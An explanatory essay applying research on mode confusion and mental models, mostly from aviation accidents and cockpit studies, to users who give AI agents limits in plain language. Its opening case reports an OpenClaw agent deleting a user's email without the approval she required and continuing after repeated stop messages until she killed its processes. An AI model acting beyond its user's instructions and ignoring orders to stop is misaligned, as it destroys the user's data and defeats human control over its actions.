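# Mode Confusion, Mental Models and AI Agents: What Human-Automation Research Predicts When Users Think an Instruction Changed the Agent's Mode

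## What are modes, mental models and the two gulfs?

Mode confusion occurs when an operator is wrong about which mode a machine is in or what that mode does. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, know it best from aircraft, where pilots have crashed because they were wrong about which mode the automation was in. Users of AI agents can make a similar mistake. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to act on a user's behalf over many steps, and users often set limits for it in ordinary language. Someone who types "ask me before you delete anything" may believe the agent is now in an ask-first mode, when only the text the model reads has changed.

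### Summer Yue's inbox

In a much-discussed example from February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer (hers was a Mac mini) and takes instructions through chat apps. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old mail from some of her accounts when she gave it one more inbox. She told it to check this inbox too and suggest what it would archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). The same routine had worked for weeks on a small trial inbox, which she called her toy inbox.

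On the real inbox, the agent started deleting emails without waiting for her. The screenshot shows commands to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list, with a comment about looping "until we clear everything old". At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes by hand.

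How much mail she lost is unclear. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports hundreds of messages, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted to delete" them. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the researcher Kate Crawford told an audience in Barcelona that the agent had deleted the entire inbox. Crawford's claim is probably too strong, since the commands in the screenshot spared recent mail and the keep list.

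Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software replaces earlier parts of a long session with a summary, and that her instruction was lost in the process. She called it a "rookie mistake" and blamed overconfidence after the weeks of success. Windows Central reports that before the incident she had deleted every line she could find in the agent's instruction files that told it to be proactive, and that she wondered afterwards whether she had missed one. Compaction is the likely cause, but it is not established, because the press accounts repeat her diagnosis without providing a log of the session.

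The agent then apologized to her, admitted that it had violated her instruction, and reported that it had saved a hard rule to its memory: show the plan, get approval, then execute. Tom's Hardware points out that such a memory file survives compaction, which a chat message may not. The saved rule is still text for the model to read.

### What an agent consists of

The language model inside an agent only takes in text and produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, does everything else. It passes text to the model, runs the model's tool calls and can block them. A tool call is a piece of model output that the harness carries out, such as a command to trash an email. The context window is the limited amount of text the model can read at one time. It has to hold the user's messages, the instruction files and any data the agent has fetched, so a big inbox fills it quickly.

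A user can therefore limit an agent in two ways. A stated rule is a limit given to the agent in words, in a chat message or an instruction file. An enforced setting is a limit that software outside the model applies, whatever the model decides. OpenClaw's security documentation makes the same distinction. It describes guardrails in the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the conversation) as "soft guidance only" and leaves hard enforcement to tool policies, approval prompts and sandboxing.

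Yue's sentence was a stated rule. OpenClaw also has an enforced setting for nearly the same purpose, which the user can switch on from the same chat box. The documentation page *Slash commands* lists an "/exec" command with an "ask" option that can be set to "off", "on-miss" or "always". This option controls whether the harness asks the user for approval before it runs a command on the host computer. According to the security documentation, the default for an agent with a single trusted user is not to ask, a deliberate choice for convenience. Yue did not describe her settings, but the deletions ran without a prompt, so the setting in force did not require one.

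The same division affected her three orders to stop. The harness checks each incoming message against a list of stop phrases, and a match ends the run at once without involving the model. The code change that extended the list that week, OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, shows that it had contained only "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit", "interrupt" and the command "/stop", and that the phrase had to be the whole message. A bare "stop" would have worked, as commenters told Yue afterwards, but "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" matched nothing on the list.

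The change added both of those phrases, but its tests still treated "do not do that" as ordinary text. The release notes for version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after Yue's post, list that phrase as a stop trigger too (OpenClaw, 2026). The notes do not mention Yue, but the resemblance is unlikely to be a coincidence. OpenClaw's *FAQ* now lists all three of her messages as stop triggers and explains that, by default, the harness passes other messages sent during a run to the model at its next step. A message typed into the chat box can therefore either stop the run or be added to the text the model is reading, and the box gives the user no indication of which will happen.

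### Modes and slips

A mode is a state of a machine that determines what it does with a given input or situation. Caps lock is the standard example, used in a reading from Calvin University. When it is on, the same letter key produces a capital. A mode error happens when a person takes an action that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another, such as typing a correct password with caps lock on.

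The term "mode error" comes from the psychologist Donald Norman's work on slips. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines a slip as an action that the person did not intend. Norman sorted roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, by the stage between intention and movement at which the error began. A person can form the intention badly, activate the wrong piece of a well-learned routine, or trigger the right piece at the wrong moment. He placed mode errors in the first category and described them as an erroneous classification of the situation. In his example, a user of an experimental text editor tried to insert the word "edit" while the program was in command mode, which destroyed the whole manuscript and the ability to undo the damage.

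In that story the user typed correctly but was wrong about which of its two states the editor was in. Norman's later paper *Design rules based on analyses of human error* discusses how to prevent such errors. O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules* summarises its advice on modes, which is that the system should make its state clearly available to the user.

The kind of feedback a system gives about its mode affects how many mode errors people make. Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992), in *The prevention of mode errors through sensory feedback*, had twelve experts and twelve novices insert text into a document with a simplified version of vi, an editor notorious for its modes, while a second computer kept interrupting them. In some conditions the screen turned dark pink whenever the editor was in insert mode. In some, participants held down a foot pedal to enter insert mode instead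 of pressing a key. Both kinds of feedback reduced mode errors, but the pedal reduced them more. On the looser of two ways of counting errors, the method of switching accounted for 15.6 per cent of the variance and the screen colour for 4.8 per cent. The pedal users also got back to work faster after each interruption, which the researchers took as a sign that these users were more certain of the mode. The experts, many of whom were used to keeping track of the mode in their heads, made slightly more errors than the novices, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

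A second experiment compared a pedal that the user had to keep pressed with one that latched in place, and the first was the better reminder. Sellen and her colleagues concluded that people make fewer mode errors when they hold a mode in place themselves than when the system maintains it. Unlike with a held pedal, the user sends a typed instruction once and then has no physical or visual reminder of whether it still applies.

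### The designer's model and the user's model

Norman distinguished slips, in which a person has the right intention but the action goes wrong, from mistakes, in which the person does what they intended but the intention was wrong. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) reports Norman's explanation that such mistakes come from a faulty mental model, and adds that people detect them only after the consequences show. A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves, which they use to predict and control it.

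People build these models from whatever they happen to see, so the models can be odd. In a 1983 chapter, Norman described people who pressed the clear key on a pocket calculator several times when once was enough, because they were not sure the machine had registered it. Their model was wrong, but acting on it always worked and took only a few extra keystrokes, so they had no reason to revise it.

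Three years later, in the book *User Centered System Design*, Norman separated the designer's conceptual model from the user's own model. The designer knows, or should know, how the system works, but the user has to build a model from what Norman called the system image: the visible controls, the responses and the manuals. If the system image is misleading, even a careful user will form a wrong model, because the available evidence supports it.

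This fits Yue's case closely. In the designers' model of OpenClaw, set out in the security documentation, chat instructions influence the model and settings constrain the harness. For Yue, the system image was largely a chat thread in which she had asked the agent to wait and, for weeks, it had waited. An agent with an enforced approval setting would have behaved the same way on the toy inbox, so she could not have told the two apart from her trial. They differ only when the model stops following the rule, which never happened on that small inbox. It is harder to say whether she held the wrong mental model. A director of alignment presumably knows that a chat message is not a permission setting, and she called the lapse overconfidence, which is compatible with knowing the mechanism and forgetting to act on it.

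### The two gulfs

In a 1985 paper on direct manipulation interfaces, Edwin Hutchins, James Hollan and Norman described two gaps that every user has to cross. The gulf of execution is the distance between what a user wants and the actions the system offers for getting it. The gulf of evaluation is the distance between the system's actual state and what the user can learn of it. The paper also contrasted two styles of interface. In one, the screen is a small world that the user acts on directly, so dragging a file to the bin puts it there. In the other, the user talks to the system about a world elsewhere and learns what has happened there from the system's replies. Typed commands and agents in chat windows belong to the second style.

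Norman's 1986 chapter in the same book divides the crossing of the two gulfs into seven stages. The user establishes a goal, forms an intention, specifies a sequence of actions and executes it, then perceives the system's state, interprets it, and evaluates the result against the goal. He treated the stages as an approximation, and people skip or repeat them.

Suppose someone's goal is to clear out old mail without losing anything important. Their intention is to have the software propose deletions for them to approve before anything happens. In a conventional mail program, specifying the action is the tedious part, because the user has to discover that an option to confirm deletions exists and find the menu it is in. This difficulty is the gulf of execution. Executing the action means ticking a box. The remaining stages are nearly trivial. The user sees the tick, takes it to mean that the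 program will ask first, and finds that this is what they wanted. The gulf of evaluation is narrow because the tick shows the program's state.

With an agent, the user has the same goal and intention, but specifying the action now takes seconds because they can type the intention into the chat box almost unchanged. Pressing send executes it. The user then perceives a reply, perhaps a promise to wait for approval followed by a sensible list of suggestions, and is likely to interpret it as they would the tick, as a display of the machine's state. But the model generated the reply the same way it generates all its text, and the reply does not report a setting in the harness. The user evaluates the result favourably, but they are comparing their goal with a state they inferred from a sentence.

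Plain language therefore makes the gulf of execution look narrower than it is. Yue could have typed an English sentence or the "/exec" command. The sentence was much closer to her wish in wording, but the command was closer in effect. The gulf of evaluation widened as the session went on. If she was right about compaction, her rule dropped out of the context window in the middle of the task, and she found out from the deletions. This analysis applies Norman's terms to her account after the fact; nobody recorded what she believed at each stage.

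### The open question

A pilot who misreads an autopilot is wrong about which of several built-in states the machine is in. Yue's error looks similar because she acted as though the agent would ask first, and it did not. But the ask-first state she was counting on may have been only a line of text that the model had so far followed, not a built-in state. If her error is still the kind pilots make, decades of cockpit research should predict which of the people who now type such sentences to agents every day will make it, when they will notice, and what would help them.

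## How do trained pilots lose track of modes?

Most of what researchers know about losing track of a mode comes from airline pilots using the flight management system, a computer that stores an airliner's planned route and can fly nearly all of it. Pilots use a keyboard unit to enter a long sequence of targets, such as the altitude at each point on the route. They use a separate panel of knobs and buttons to dial in a single target, such as a heading, and select the mode that will achieve it. The mode annunciation, a set of short text labels on the main flight display, shows which modes are active and which are armed, meaning they will take over once some condition is met.

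Earl Wiener, who studied the crews of such aircraft for NASA, wrote in 1989 that they most often asked what the automation was doing, why it had done that, and what it would do next. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, wanted to find out which features of the system prompted those questions.

### What pilots reported

For *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. These pilots had flown the aircraft for 944 hours on average, yet 45 per cent agreed that its flight management system still had modes and features they did not understand.

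The researchers also asked pilots to describe particular surprises. The largest group of mode problems concerned vertical navigation, in which the computer works out a climb or descent path and then flies it. In 25 reports, pilots said they could not picture the path the computer had calculated, so they could not always anticipate what the aircraft would do to stay on it. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded. Usually, the pilot had asked for a fixed rate of climb or descent, the airspeed strayed outside its target range, and the automation switched modes to bring the speed back. The rate of climb or descent could then change dramatically.

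In one incident, the crew had entered a cruising altitude of 31,000 feet, but air traffic control held them at 29,000 and they never corrected the entry. The aircraft stayed level when it should have begun to descend, and its airspeed fell from 280 to 190 knots while the pilots worked out why. When they did start down, the computer flew the descent at 6,000 feet a minute to regain its planned path. This set off an alert at air traffic control, even though every component had worked as designed.

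Only 15 per cent of the pilots replied, all from one airline, and those with a good story were probably the most likely to reply. The reports therefore show what kinds of surprise occur but not how often. They also leave out any surprises the pilots didn't notice.

Sarter then watched ten crews learn to fly the 737-300 in fifteen simulator sessions. After the early sessions, the pilots had little trouble with basics such as entering data in the right format. Their later difficulties were with how the parts of the system fit together. A pilot might correctly describe what the autothrottle, which controls engine power, does during a normal takeoff but be unable to apply this knowledge to an aborted takeoff.

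### Twenty pilots on a flight to San Francisco

Sarter and Woods then tested twenty airline pilots on these problems. Fourteen had line experience in highly automated aircraft, about 1,000 hours on average, and the other six were finishing their training on the 737-300. Each flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco on a training simulator, while an instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control. The researchers built awkward events into the flight and asked questions during its quieter phases.

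Fewer than six of the pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up an approach. On seven less routine tasks, more than fourteen of them did.

One of these tasks was to abort a takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle will push the throttles forward again if the pilot only pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. When the researchers asked for the procedure, sixteen of the twenty pilots left out this step. Thirteen of them did not understand how the autothrottle behaves during takeoff, and the other three understood it but did not apply that knowledge. One of the four who answered correctly thought disconnecting was just standard procedure and could not explain what it prevented.

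Another task was to leave the automatic approach after the aircraft had locked on to the radio beams that lead to the runway. A controller might ask for this at short notice, to avoid another aircraft. Three pilots knew all three ways to do it, and seven could not name any. Seven more named a correct method and at least one that would not have worked, though the report's discussion gives the number who suggested a wrong method as fourteen.

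Later the researchers switched off the beam that guides the aircraft's descent. The beam's indicator and the bars that show the pilot where to steer vanished from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at it.

A smaller finding is the closest to the inbox case. On eleven occasions a pilot entered a new target correctly but did not switch on a mode that would act on it. In seven of these, no mode that would have used the entry was active afterwards, and in the other four the pilot left the aircraft in a temporary mode that ignored it. Five of the six trainees did this at least once, as did two of the fourteen experienced pilots. Sarter and Woods suggested that pilots were treating the system like a human colleague, who would understand from the new altitude alone that he should go there. Someone who types a rule to an AI agent may be making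 the same assumption, although this is an inference that the experiment did not test.

The experiment could overstate or understate how often pilots make these errors in flight. Several of the tests, including the aborted takeoff, asked pilots what they would do, and a pilot on a real runway might do better or worse. Sarter and Woods also chose situations that rarely arise in ordinary flying, so the error rates do not apply to an average flight. But the instructor had told the pilots not to hurry, so they answered without the time pressure that makes these situations dangerous.

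### Failing to look and failing to understand

The 737-300 had an early computerised cockpit, but mode errors also occurred in the Airbus A320, whose automation has more authority to act by itself. Sarter and Woods studied A320 pilots in a survey published in 1997 and a full-flight simulator study published in 2000. They also found automation surprises, events in which the automation does something its operator does not expect, and more opportunities for pilots to step in late, or not at all, while the aircraft was doing something undesirable. They suggested that the reason might be the greater autonomy of the A320's systems and the tighter links between them.

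None of this settled whether pilots fail to look at the mode annunciation or look at it and fail to understand it. To find out, Sarter, Randall Mumaw of Boeing and Christopher Wickens of the University of Illinois ran an eye-tracking study, published in 2007. Mumaw described the design in *What's it doing now?* (2000), when the analysis was just beginning. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The researchers recorded where the pilots looked and tested their knowledge of the modes afterwards. They also put false labels in the mode annunciation at three points in the flight.

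The pilots spent far more of their attention on basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, than on the mode labels. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed automatic changes. Looking at a label did not always lead them to correct the mode. *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, by Mumaw and Billman, describes an event in which the researchers put a cruising aircraft into a vertical navigation mode labelled "VNAV ALT", in which it would not start down at the planned point. The pilots needed "VNAV PTH" instead. Four of the twenty had the right mode in time. Nine of the other sixteen looked at the "VNAV ALT" label but did nothing about it, and many of those whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised.

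A failure to look could explain what happened with the other seven pilots, but it cannot fully explain what happened with the nine. Mumaw and Billman point out that an eye-tracker records where the eyes point, and a pilot can look at a label while thinking about a radio call. The nine may not have taken in the label, or may have read it without knowing what it meant for the descent. The false labels are weaker evidence than this event, since a pilot who ignores a wrong label while the aircraft is flying correctly may be sensibly relying on the aircraft's behavior.

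A much-repeated figure is that pilots miss 30 to 40 per cent of mode changes. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008), an article in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, takes it from a 2004 conference paper by Daniel Boorman and Mumaw, both of Boeing. They attributed it to "Boeing research" and added that pilots miss these changes even though a green box appears briefly around each new label. The quoted passage describes no experiment, gives no number of pilots and does not define what counts as detecting a change. The figure may come from the 747 study, which Mumaw had worked on four years earlier, but this is a guess. It is best read as a company's summary of its own research. Pilots can also miss many mode changes without harm, for instance when the aircraft does what they expected anyway.

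The same article reports a 1995 experiment in which researchers made a simulator's vertical mode change without any command from the pilot. The labels changed normally each time, yet 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path.

### Why mode error was too narrow an idea

Norman's text editor destroyed the manuscript only because someone typed. Sarter and Woods argued that the idea of mode error fitted devices like this, which respond only to their user, but could not describe what they had seen in cockpits.

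A flight management system changes mode when a pilot tells it to, when the aircraft reaches a target such as a chosen altitude, and when the system intervenes to keep the aircraft within safe limits. A pilot who is right about the mode can therefore become wrong without touching anything. The pilot's error can be a failure to step in while the automation does the wrong thing, which Sarter and Woods called an error of omission. In a word processor the wrong result usually appears at once, but a pilot's error may stay hidden for a long time, because a wrong setting can produce the same flight as the right one until the aircraft reaches the point where the two differ.

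For these reasons they shifted attention from the wrong action to what the operator knows. Mode awareness is an operator's knowledge of the current mode, what it does and what will change it. Their wording emphasizes the ability to track and anticipate what the automation does. Under this definition, a pilot who reads the current mode label correctly may still lack mode awareness.

Javaux, Masson and De Keyser (1994), in *Beware of Agents when Flying Aircraft*, made the same distinction in terms of the machine. They called the simplest resources functions. The seat-belt sign is an example, because the effect of switching it on depends only on the situation at that moment. Lowering the landing gear takes several steps, but the starting conditions still determine the whole sequence. Agents, in their sense, also respond to conditions that change while they run, as the flight management system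 does. To predict what an agent will do, the pilot has to know both what the button does and how the system will respond to coming circumstances. They believed that some cockpit problems arose because designers had given agents the kind of interface that suits functions.

### How pilots fall behind the automation

Woods and Sarter (1998) concluded in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* that surprises are most likely when automation acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, users have gaps in their mental models, and feedback about what the automation is doing and will do next is weak.

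A mode can change without a command from the pilots, and the change can be easy to miss. In December 2007 a Boeing 737-700 captain reported to NASA's incident database that his aircraft had been turning towards an assigned heading when it hit turbulence from the aircraft ahead. A mode called control wheel steering replaced the one that was following the heading, and neither pilot noticed. The aircraft kept turning until air traffic control intervened, by which time it was about 70 degrees off course. Rosenkrans quotes this report and includes others like it.

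Modes also interact, so the effect of one control depends on the state of several others. A typical airliner has about 25 modes for thrust, direction and height, according to the Boeing paper he cites. In the A320's open descent mode, the engines go to idle and the automation ignores any altitude limits the pilots have programmed. Sarter and Woods listed three ways to enter this mode. A pilot can select a lower altitude and pull the altitude knob, pull the speed knob while a particular other mode is active, or just select a lower altitude when the aircraft is already closing in on the previous one. Dialling in a new altitude therefore has a different effect close to the target altitude than during the rest of the climb or descent. The third way of entering the mode contributed to a fatal crash at Bangalore in 1990.

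In a milder case, eight of the twenty pilots in the 737 simulator switched on the approach mode without first lowering the altitude set on the panel. The panel setting overrode the approach, so the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, which surprised the pilots.

The displays do little to help with this. A label such as "VNAV ALT" identifies a mode, but the pilot has to remember what the mode will do at the top of the descent. Some displays can also mislead. On one aircraft, pilots entered either a rate or an angle of descent in the same window, where 2,500 feet a minute looked almost the same as 2.5 degrees, and only the display mode distinguished them. In a later review, Mumaw notes that a handful of redesigned interfaces had removed or reduced pilots' confusion, which suggests that the display itself causes part of the problem. He attributes the failure to adopt such designs largely to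 costs, including certification and retraining.

No pilot watches the mode labels constantly, though doing so could in principle make up for poor labels. Much of a flight is uneventful and the busy parts are full of other work, so pilots look at the labels when they expect a change. That works only if their expectations are right. A pilot who does not know that a mode can disengage by itself has no reason to check whether it has, and so misses the evidence that would correct the mistake. Woods and Sarter found that crews generally discover the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour, when it flies past its descent point or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then there may be little time to recover.

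Finally, pilots can know a fact and not use it, as did the three who understood the autothrottle but left it connected. Educational psychologists call this inert knowledge. Sarter and Woods blamed training that taught recipes for standard tasks. They also suspected that many pilots did not know where their knowledge ended. "I never knew that I did not know this," one participant commented. These gaps rarely cause trouble, because the familiar modes are enough for most flights and a pilot who gets confused can fall back on a simpler one. Norman's calculator users kept their wrong model for much the same reason.

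Experience helped with a few tasks in the 737 simulator, but Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe found no such benefit in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*. They asked 202 airline pilots to explain in writing why automation that was working properly had done something unexpected, and could use 178 of the replies. When an aircraft overshot the radio beam it was meant to join, 83 per cent of the pilots gave only sound explanations, compared with 21 per cent when vertical navigation missed an altitude restriction. Scores were unrelated to rank, flying hours or years of flying.

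Mauro and colleagues attribute the spread to the scenarios' complexity. A pilot flying by hand can also overshoot a beam for the same physical reasons, but nothing in manual flight resembles the hidden calculations behind a computed descent. This explanation is plausible, but they ranked the scenarios by complexity when discussing the results, so it is an interpretation of five cases. Pilots filling in a form also lack the displays that might have helped them work out the answer.

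Both simulator experiments also tested pilots individually, with a researcher or instructor in the other seat, although airliners carry two pilots partly so that one can catch what the other misses. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, notes that there has been very little research on how crews monitor together. The figures for individuals could overstate what a real crew would miss, though neither pilot in the 737-700 noticed that their turn had gone wrong.

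### Is lost mode awareness an explanation?

Some researchers doubt that terms like these explain anything. In a 2004 paper, *Human factors and folk models*, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that such constructs replace one label with another instead of breaking a big idea into smaller things that researchers can measure. They also argued that no observation could prove the constructs wrong, and that people soon apply them to situations they were never meant for. Their main example was complacency, the supposed tendency of operators to trust automation too much, but the argument extends to situation awareness, an operator's grasp of what is going on around them.

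Applied to modes, the first charge is that "lost mode awareness" only redescribes an event while sounding like its cause. For example, an investigator might conclude that a crew let the aircraft descend too fast because they had lost mode awareness, but cite only the descent as evidence that they had lost it. The phrase also tends to place the fault in the pilots' heads, which is the opposite of what Sarter and Woods intended.

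Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens, who had worked on the 747 study, replied in 2008. They defended situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation, and argued that a large body of experiments supports all three. Researchers can measure each one through behaviour, physiology or people's own ratings, separately from task performance. For situation awareness, they can also compare the operator's beliefs with the true state of the world. Because researchers can measure these constructs separately from a failure, they can use them to make predictions about it that could turn out false.

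The reply did not deal specifically with mode awareness, but the same test applies to it, and the main difficulty is measurement. One well-known method is to freeze a simulator, blank the displays and ask the pilot what was happening. Sarter and Woods objected that the question reminds the pilot of what matters, so the answer cannot show what the pilot would have thought of unprompted. Their own method of planting events and watching the response infers awareness from performance, which is the weakness Dekker and Hollnagel described. Sarter and Woods knew this and used interviews after the flight to reduce the problem.

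The two sides were closer on the general point than the exchange suggests. Woods had co-written an earlier paper with Dekker that the 2008 reply also attacked. In 1993, he and Sarter had called situation awareness "just a label" for several mental processes, such as directing attention and keeping track of what influences the automation. They wanted researchers to study those processes instead of searching for the right definition.

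The 747 study comes closest to doing so. It recorded whether each pilot looked at the label, what he did next, and what he knew about the mode when questioned afterwards. A pilot could pass one of these checks and fail another, as nine did when they looked at "VNAV ALT" but did not act on it. Dekker and Hollnagel's charge of relabelling is much weaker when "lost mode awareness" is used this way, as shorthand for a chain of steps that can each fail separately. The charge is still strong when an investigator has only the flight path and infers the crew's beliefs from it.

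## What did crews in mode-related accidents believe?

Investigators of four well-known accidents had to work out what the crews believed, and each crew seems to have been wrong about the automation in a different way. The investigators did not group the accidents like this, and two of the cases fit the grouping only on one reading of the evidence.

### Korean Air Lines 007: a mode that never engaged

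In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Boeing 747 that had strayed over Soviet territory on its way from Anchorage to Seoul, killing everyone aboard. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, reported on the loss that year and again in 1993, after Russia had released the aircraft's recorders.

The autopilot could steer in two ways. In heading mode, it held whatever compass heading the pilot dialed in. Under the inertial navigation system (INS), which calculates the aircraft's position from its movements, it followed a programmed route. The crew used heading mode after takeoff and should then have turned a switch to let the INS steer. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Death of Korean Air Lines Flight 007*, turning the switch gave the INS control only if the aircraft was within 7.5 miles of its route. If the aircraft was farther away or flying away from the route, the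 autopilot kept holding its old heading until the aircraft came close enough.

Three minutes after takeoff the aircraft reached a magnetic heading of about 245 degrees and held it for more than five hours, until the attack. ICAO concluded that the crew had either left the autopilot in heading mode or switched to INS when the aircraft was already too far from the route, and had not noticed.

The crew behaved as if the INS was steering. They radioed their positions and estimated when they would reach the next ones. The INS displays would have supported this belief, because they showed a waypoint as passed once the aircraft drew level with it, even if it was far off to one side. ICAO listed other indications that contradicted the belief, including a growing figure for the distance off track, coordinates that did not match the waypoints, and a needle that would have shown the maximum deviation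 at Bethel, a radio beacon in western Alaska. The aircraft passed Bethel 12 nautical miles off course after 49 minutes, when the INS should have been accurate to within 2 miles for each hour of flight. Later the crew discussed with another Korean Air Lines flight why the two aircraft had different winds in what they believed was the same area.

The mode panels gave the crew little help because, as ICAO noted, they had no indication for heading mode. If the crew had turned the switch too late, the panels would have shown the INS mode as armed but not in operation. If they had never turned it, the only clue would have been a missing label.

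ICAO had firm evidence that the autopilot was in heading mode. The heading was too steady for a human to have flown it, and under INS control it would have changed with the route and with the shifting difference between magnetic and true north. The recorders could not show whether anyone had turned the switch to INS. If a pilot did, the crew had asked for INS mode and not got it, much as Yue's "STOP OPENCLAW" matched nothing on the list of stop phrases. If nobody did, the crew had only intended to select it. The NASA researcher Immanuel Barshi, in *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (2024), calls the loss "likely the result, in part" of pilots not recognising that the aircraft had stayed in heading mode.

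### Air Inter 148: a number entered in the wrong mode

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) describes a hurried change of plan. The crew had meant to approach one end of the runway by instruments and then circle round to land from the other, but the controller warned that departing traffic would delay them. They were too high and too fast to go straight in to the runway in use, so they decided to fly the complete published approach to it, and the controller offered radar guidance to shorten the procedure. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, only 162 of the captain's 8,806 flying hours were on the A320, and the first officer had just 61 hours on the type.

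The approach required a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet a minute at their speed, but the aircraft descended at about 3,300 feet a minute. Its autopilot could follow either an angle or a rate of descent. Pilots chose between the two with a button, but used the same knob to set the value and the same window to read it. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared there as "-3.3", and a rate of 3,300 feet a minute as "-33". The captain probably dialled in the angle while the autopilot was set to follow a rate.

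If so, the crew thought they were on a normal approach path while the autopilot followed the panel's command and descended four times as fast. The controller cleared them for the final approach at 18:19 and the aircraft hit the mountain at 18:20, so they had about a minute to notice, at night and in cloud. Adenot and Nehme argue in *A320 Strasbourg 1992 Accident Analysis* that the cockpit transcript shows the crew were more worried about heading than about altitude and speed.

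The recommendations after the crash indicate which information was hard to see. The Commission of Investigation recommended showing the target rate or angle on the primary flight display, where pilots had learned to check the result of what they entered on the panel. It also recommended that the panel show the values in unambiguous units and that the vertical speed be easier to read and notice.

Seven weeks before the Strasbourg accident, the captain had overridden the autopilot when his A320's descent rate unexpectedly rose to 5,000 feet a minute as it was levelling off. Neither the airline nor the manufacturer could explain the event. He therefore knew that the automation could take the aircraft down much faster than he intended, so he probably did not notice it happening at Strasbourg. This is an inference from his earlier behavior, and the commission did not draw it.

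The investigators were much less sure about how the descent began. The University of Bielefeld's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg* notes that the investigators reached no definitive explanation and based their recommendations on all the possible scenarios. The conclusions quoted in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* show that the investigators did not rule out a failure of the control panel, though they thought the design of the mode controls could have contributed.

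Even without a failure, the captain may not have been confused about the mode. One of Adenot and Nehme's hypotheses is that he forgot to change from rate to angle, and so was wrong about the mode. Another is that he meant to use a rate but dialled 3.3 without thinking because he had worked out that figure for the approach briefing, in which case he was right about the mode but entered the wrong number. Both errors would have produced the same descent.

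### China Airlines 140: a mode nobody meant to select

On 26 April 1994 the first officer of an Airbus A300 was flying an approach to Nagoya by hand when he accidentally triggered the "go lever". The lever selects go-around mode, which pilots use to abandon a landing and climb away. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), thrust increased and the aircraft rose above its approach path. The crew then engaged the autopilots with go-around mode still active, and the first officer followed the captain's instructions to keep pushing the control wheel forward to get back down.

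The automation was set to climb, so the autopilot countered the pilot's push by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface at the tail, to its full nose-up position. The nose eventually pitched up steeply, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. Only 7 of the 271 people aboard survived (US National Transportation Safety Board, 1994).

On the cockpit recording, the captain points out that the first officer has triggered the go lever and orders him to disengage it, so the captain knew about the mode change, at least at first. The crew seem to have been wrong about whether they had left go-around mode, or about what pushing on the wheel would do while it was active. FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines* summarises the error as trying to override the autopilot by hand instead of disengaging the mode. The Japanese investigators also criticised the design of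 the flight-control computer system and the airline's training.

The investigators knew more about the sequence of modes than about what the pilots saw. The go-around labels should have stayed on the flight mode annunciator (FMA) throughout, but the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission titled its illustration of them "Assumed FMA Displays". Neither pilot survived, so no one could ask them whether they had read the labels or what they had expected the autopilot to do.

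This accident began with an unintended mode change, but something else made it fatal. The captain already knew the mode had changed, so a more prominent display of the change would not have given him new information.

### Asiana 214: a mode that did less than the pilot thought

The best evidence of a pilot's beliefs comes from the San Francisco accident of 6 July 2013, because the pilots survived and investigators interviewed them. A Boeing 777 came in too low and too slow and struck the sea wall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people aboard died.

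The pilot flying was a captain in training on the 777, and his instructor was supervising a trainee for the first time. The radio beam that normally guides the descent was out of service, and the aircraft was too high. To descend faster, the trainee selected flight level change, a mode that flies the aircraft towards the altitude set on the panel. He had just set that altitude to 3,000 feet in case he had to abandon the landing, so the automation began a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into a mode labelled "HOLD", in which it does not move the levers or control speed.

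The pilot flying Asiana Airlines 214 said in an interview that the autothrottle would always maintain the selected speed while it was on, and would take over again when he released the levers (NTSB account, reproduced in Albright, 2020, *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214*). He thought it would add power by itself if the aircraft became too slow, much like a protection system on the Airbus A320 he had flown before. He also said he was not confident in his understanding of the 777's automation.

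The 777 has a feature that engages the autothrottle to add power when the aircraft gets too slow. According to Informa Markets, it works even when the autothrottle is completely disconnected, but not when it is connected and in HOLD.

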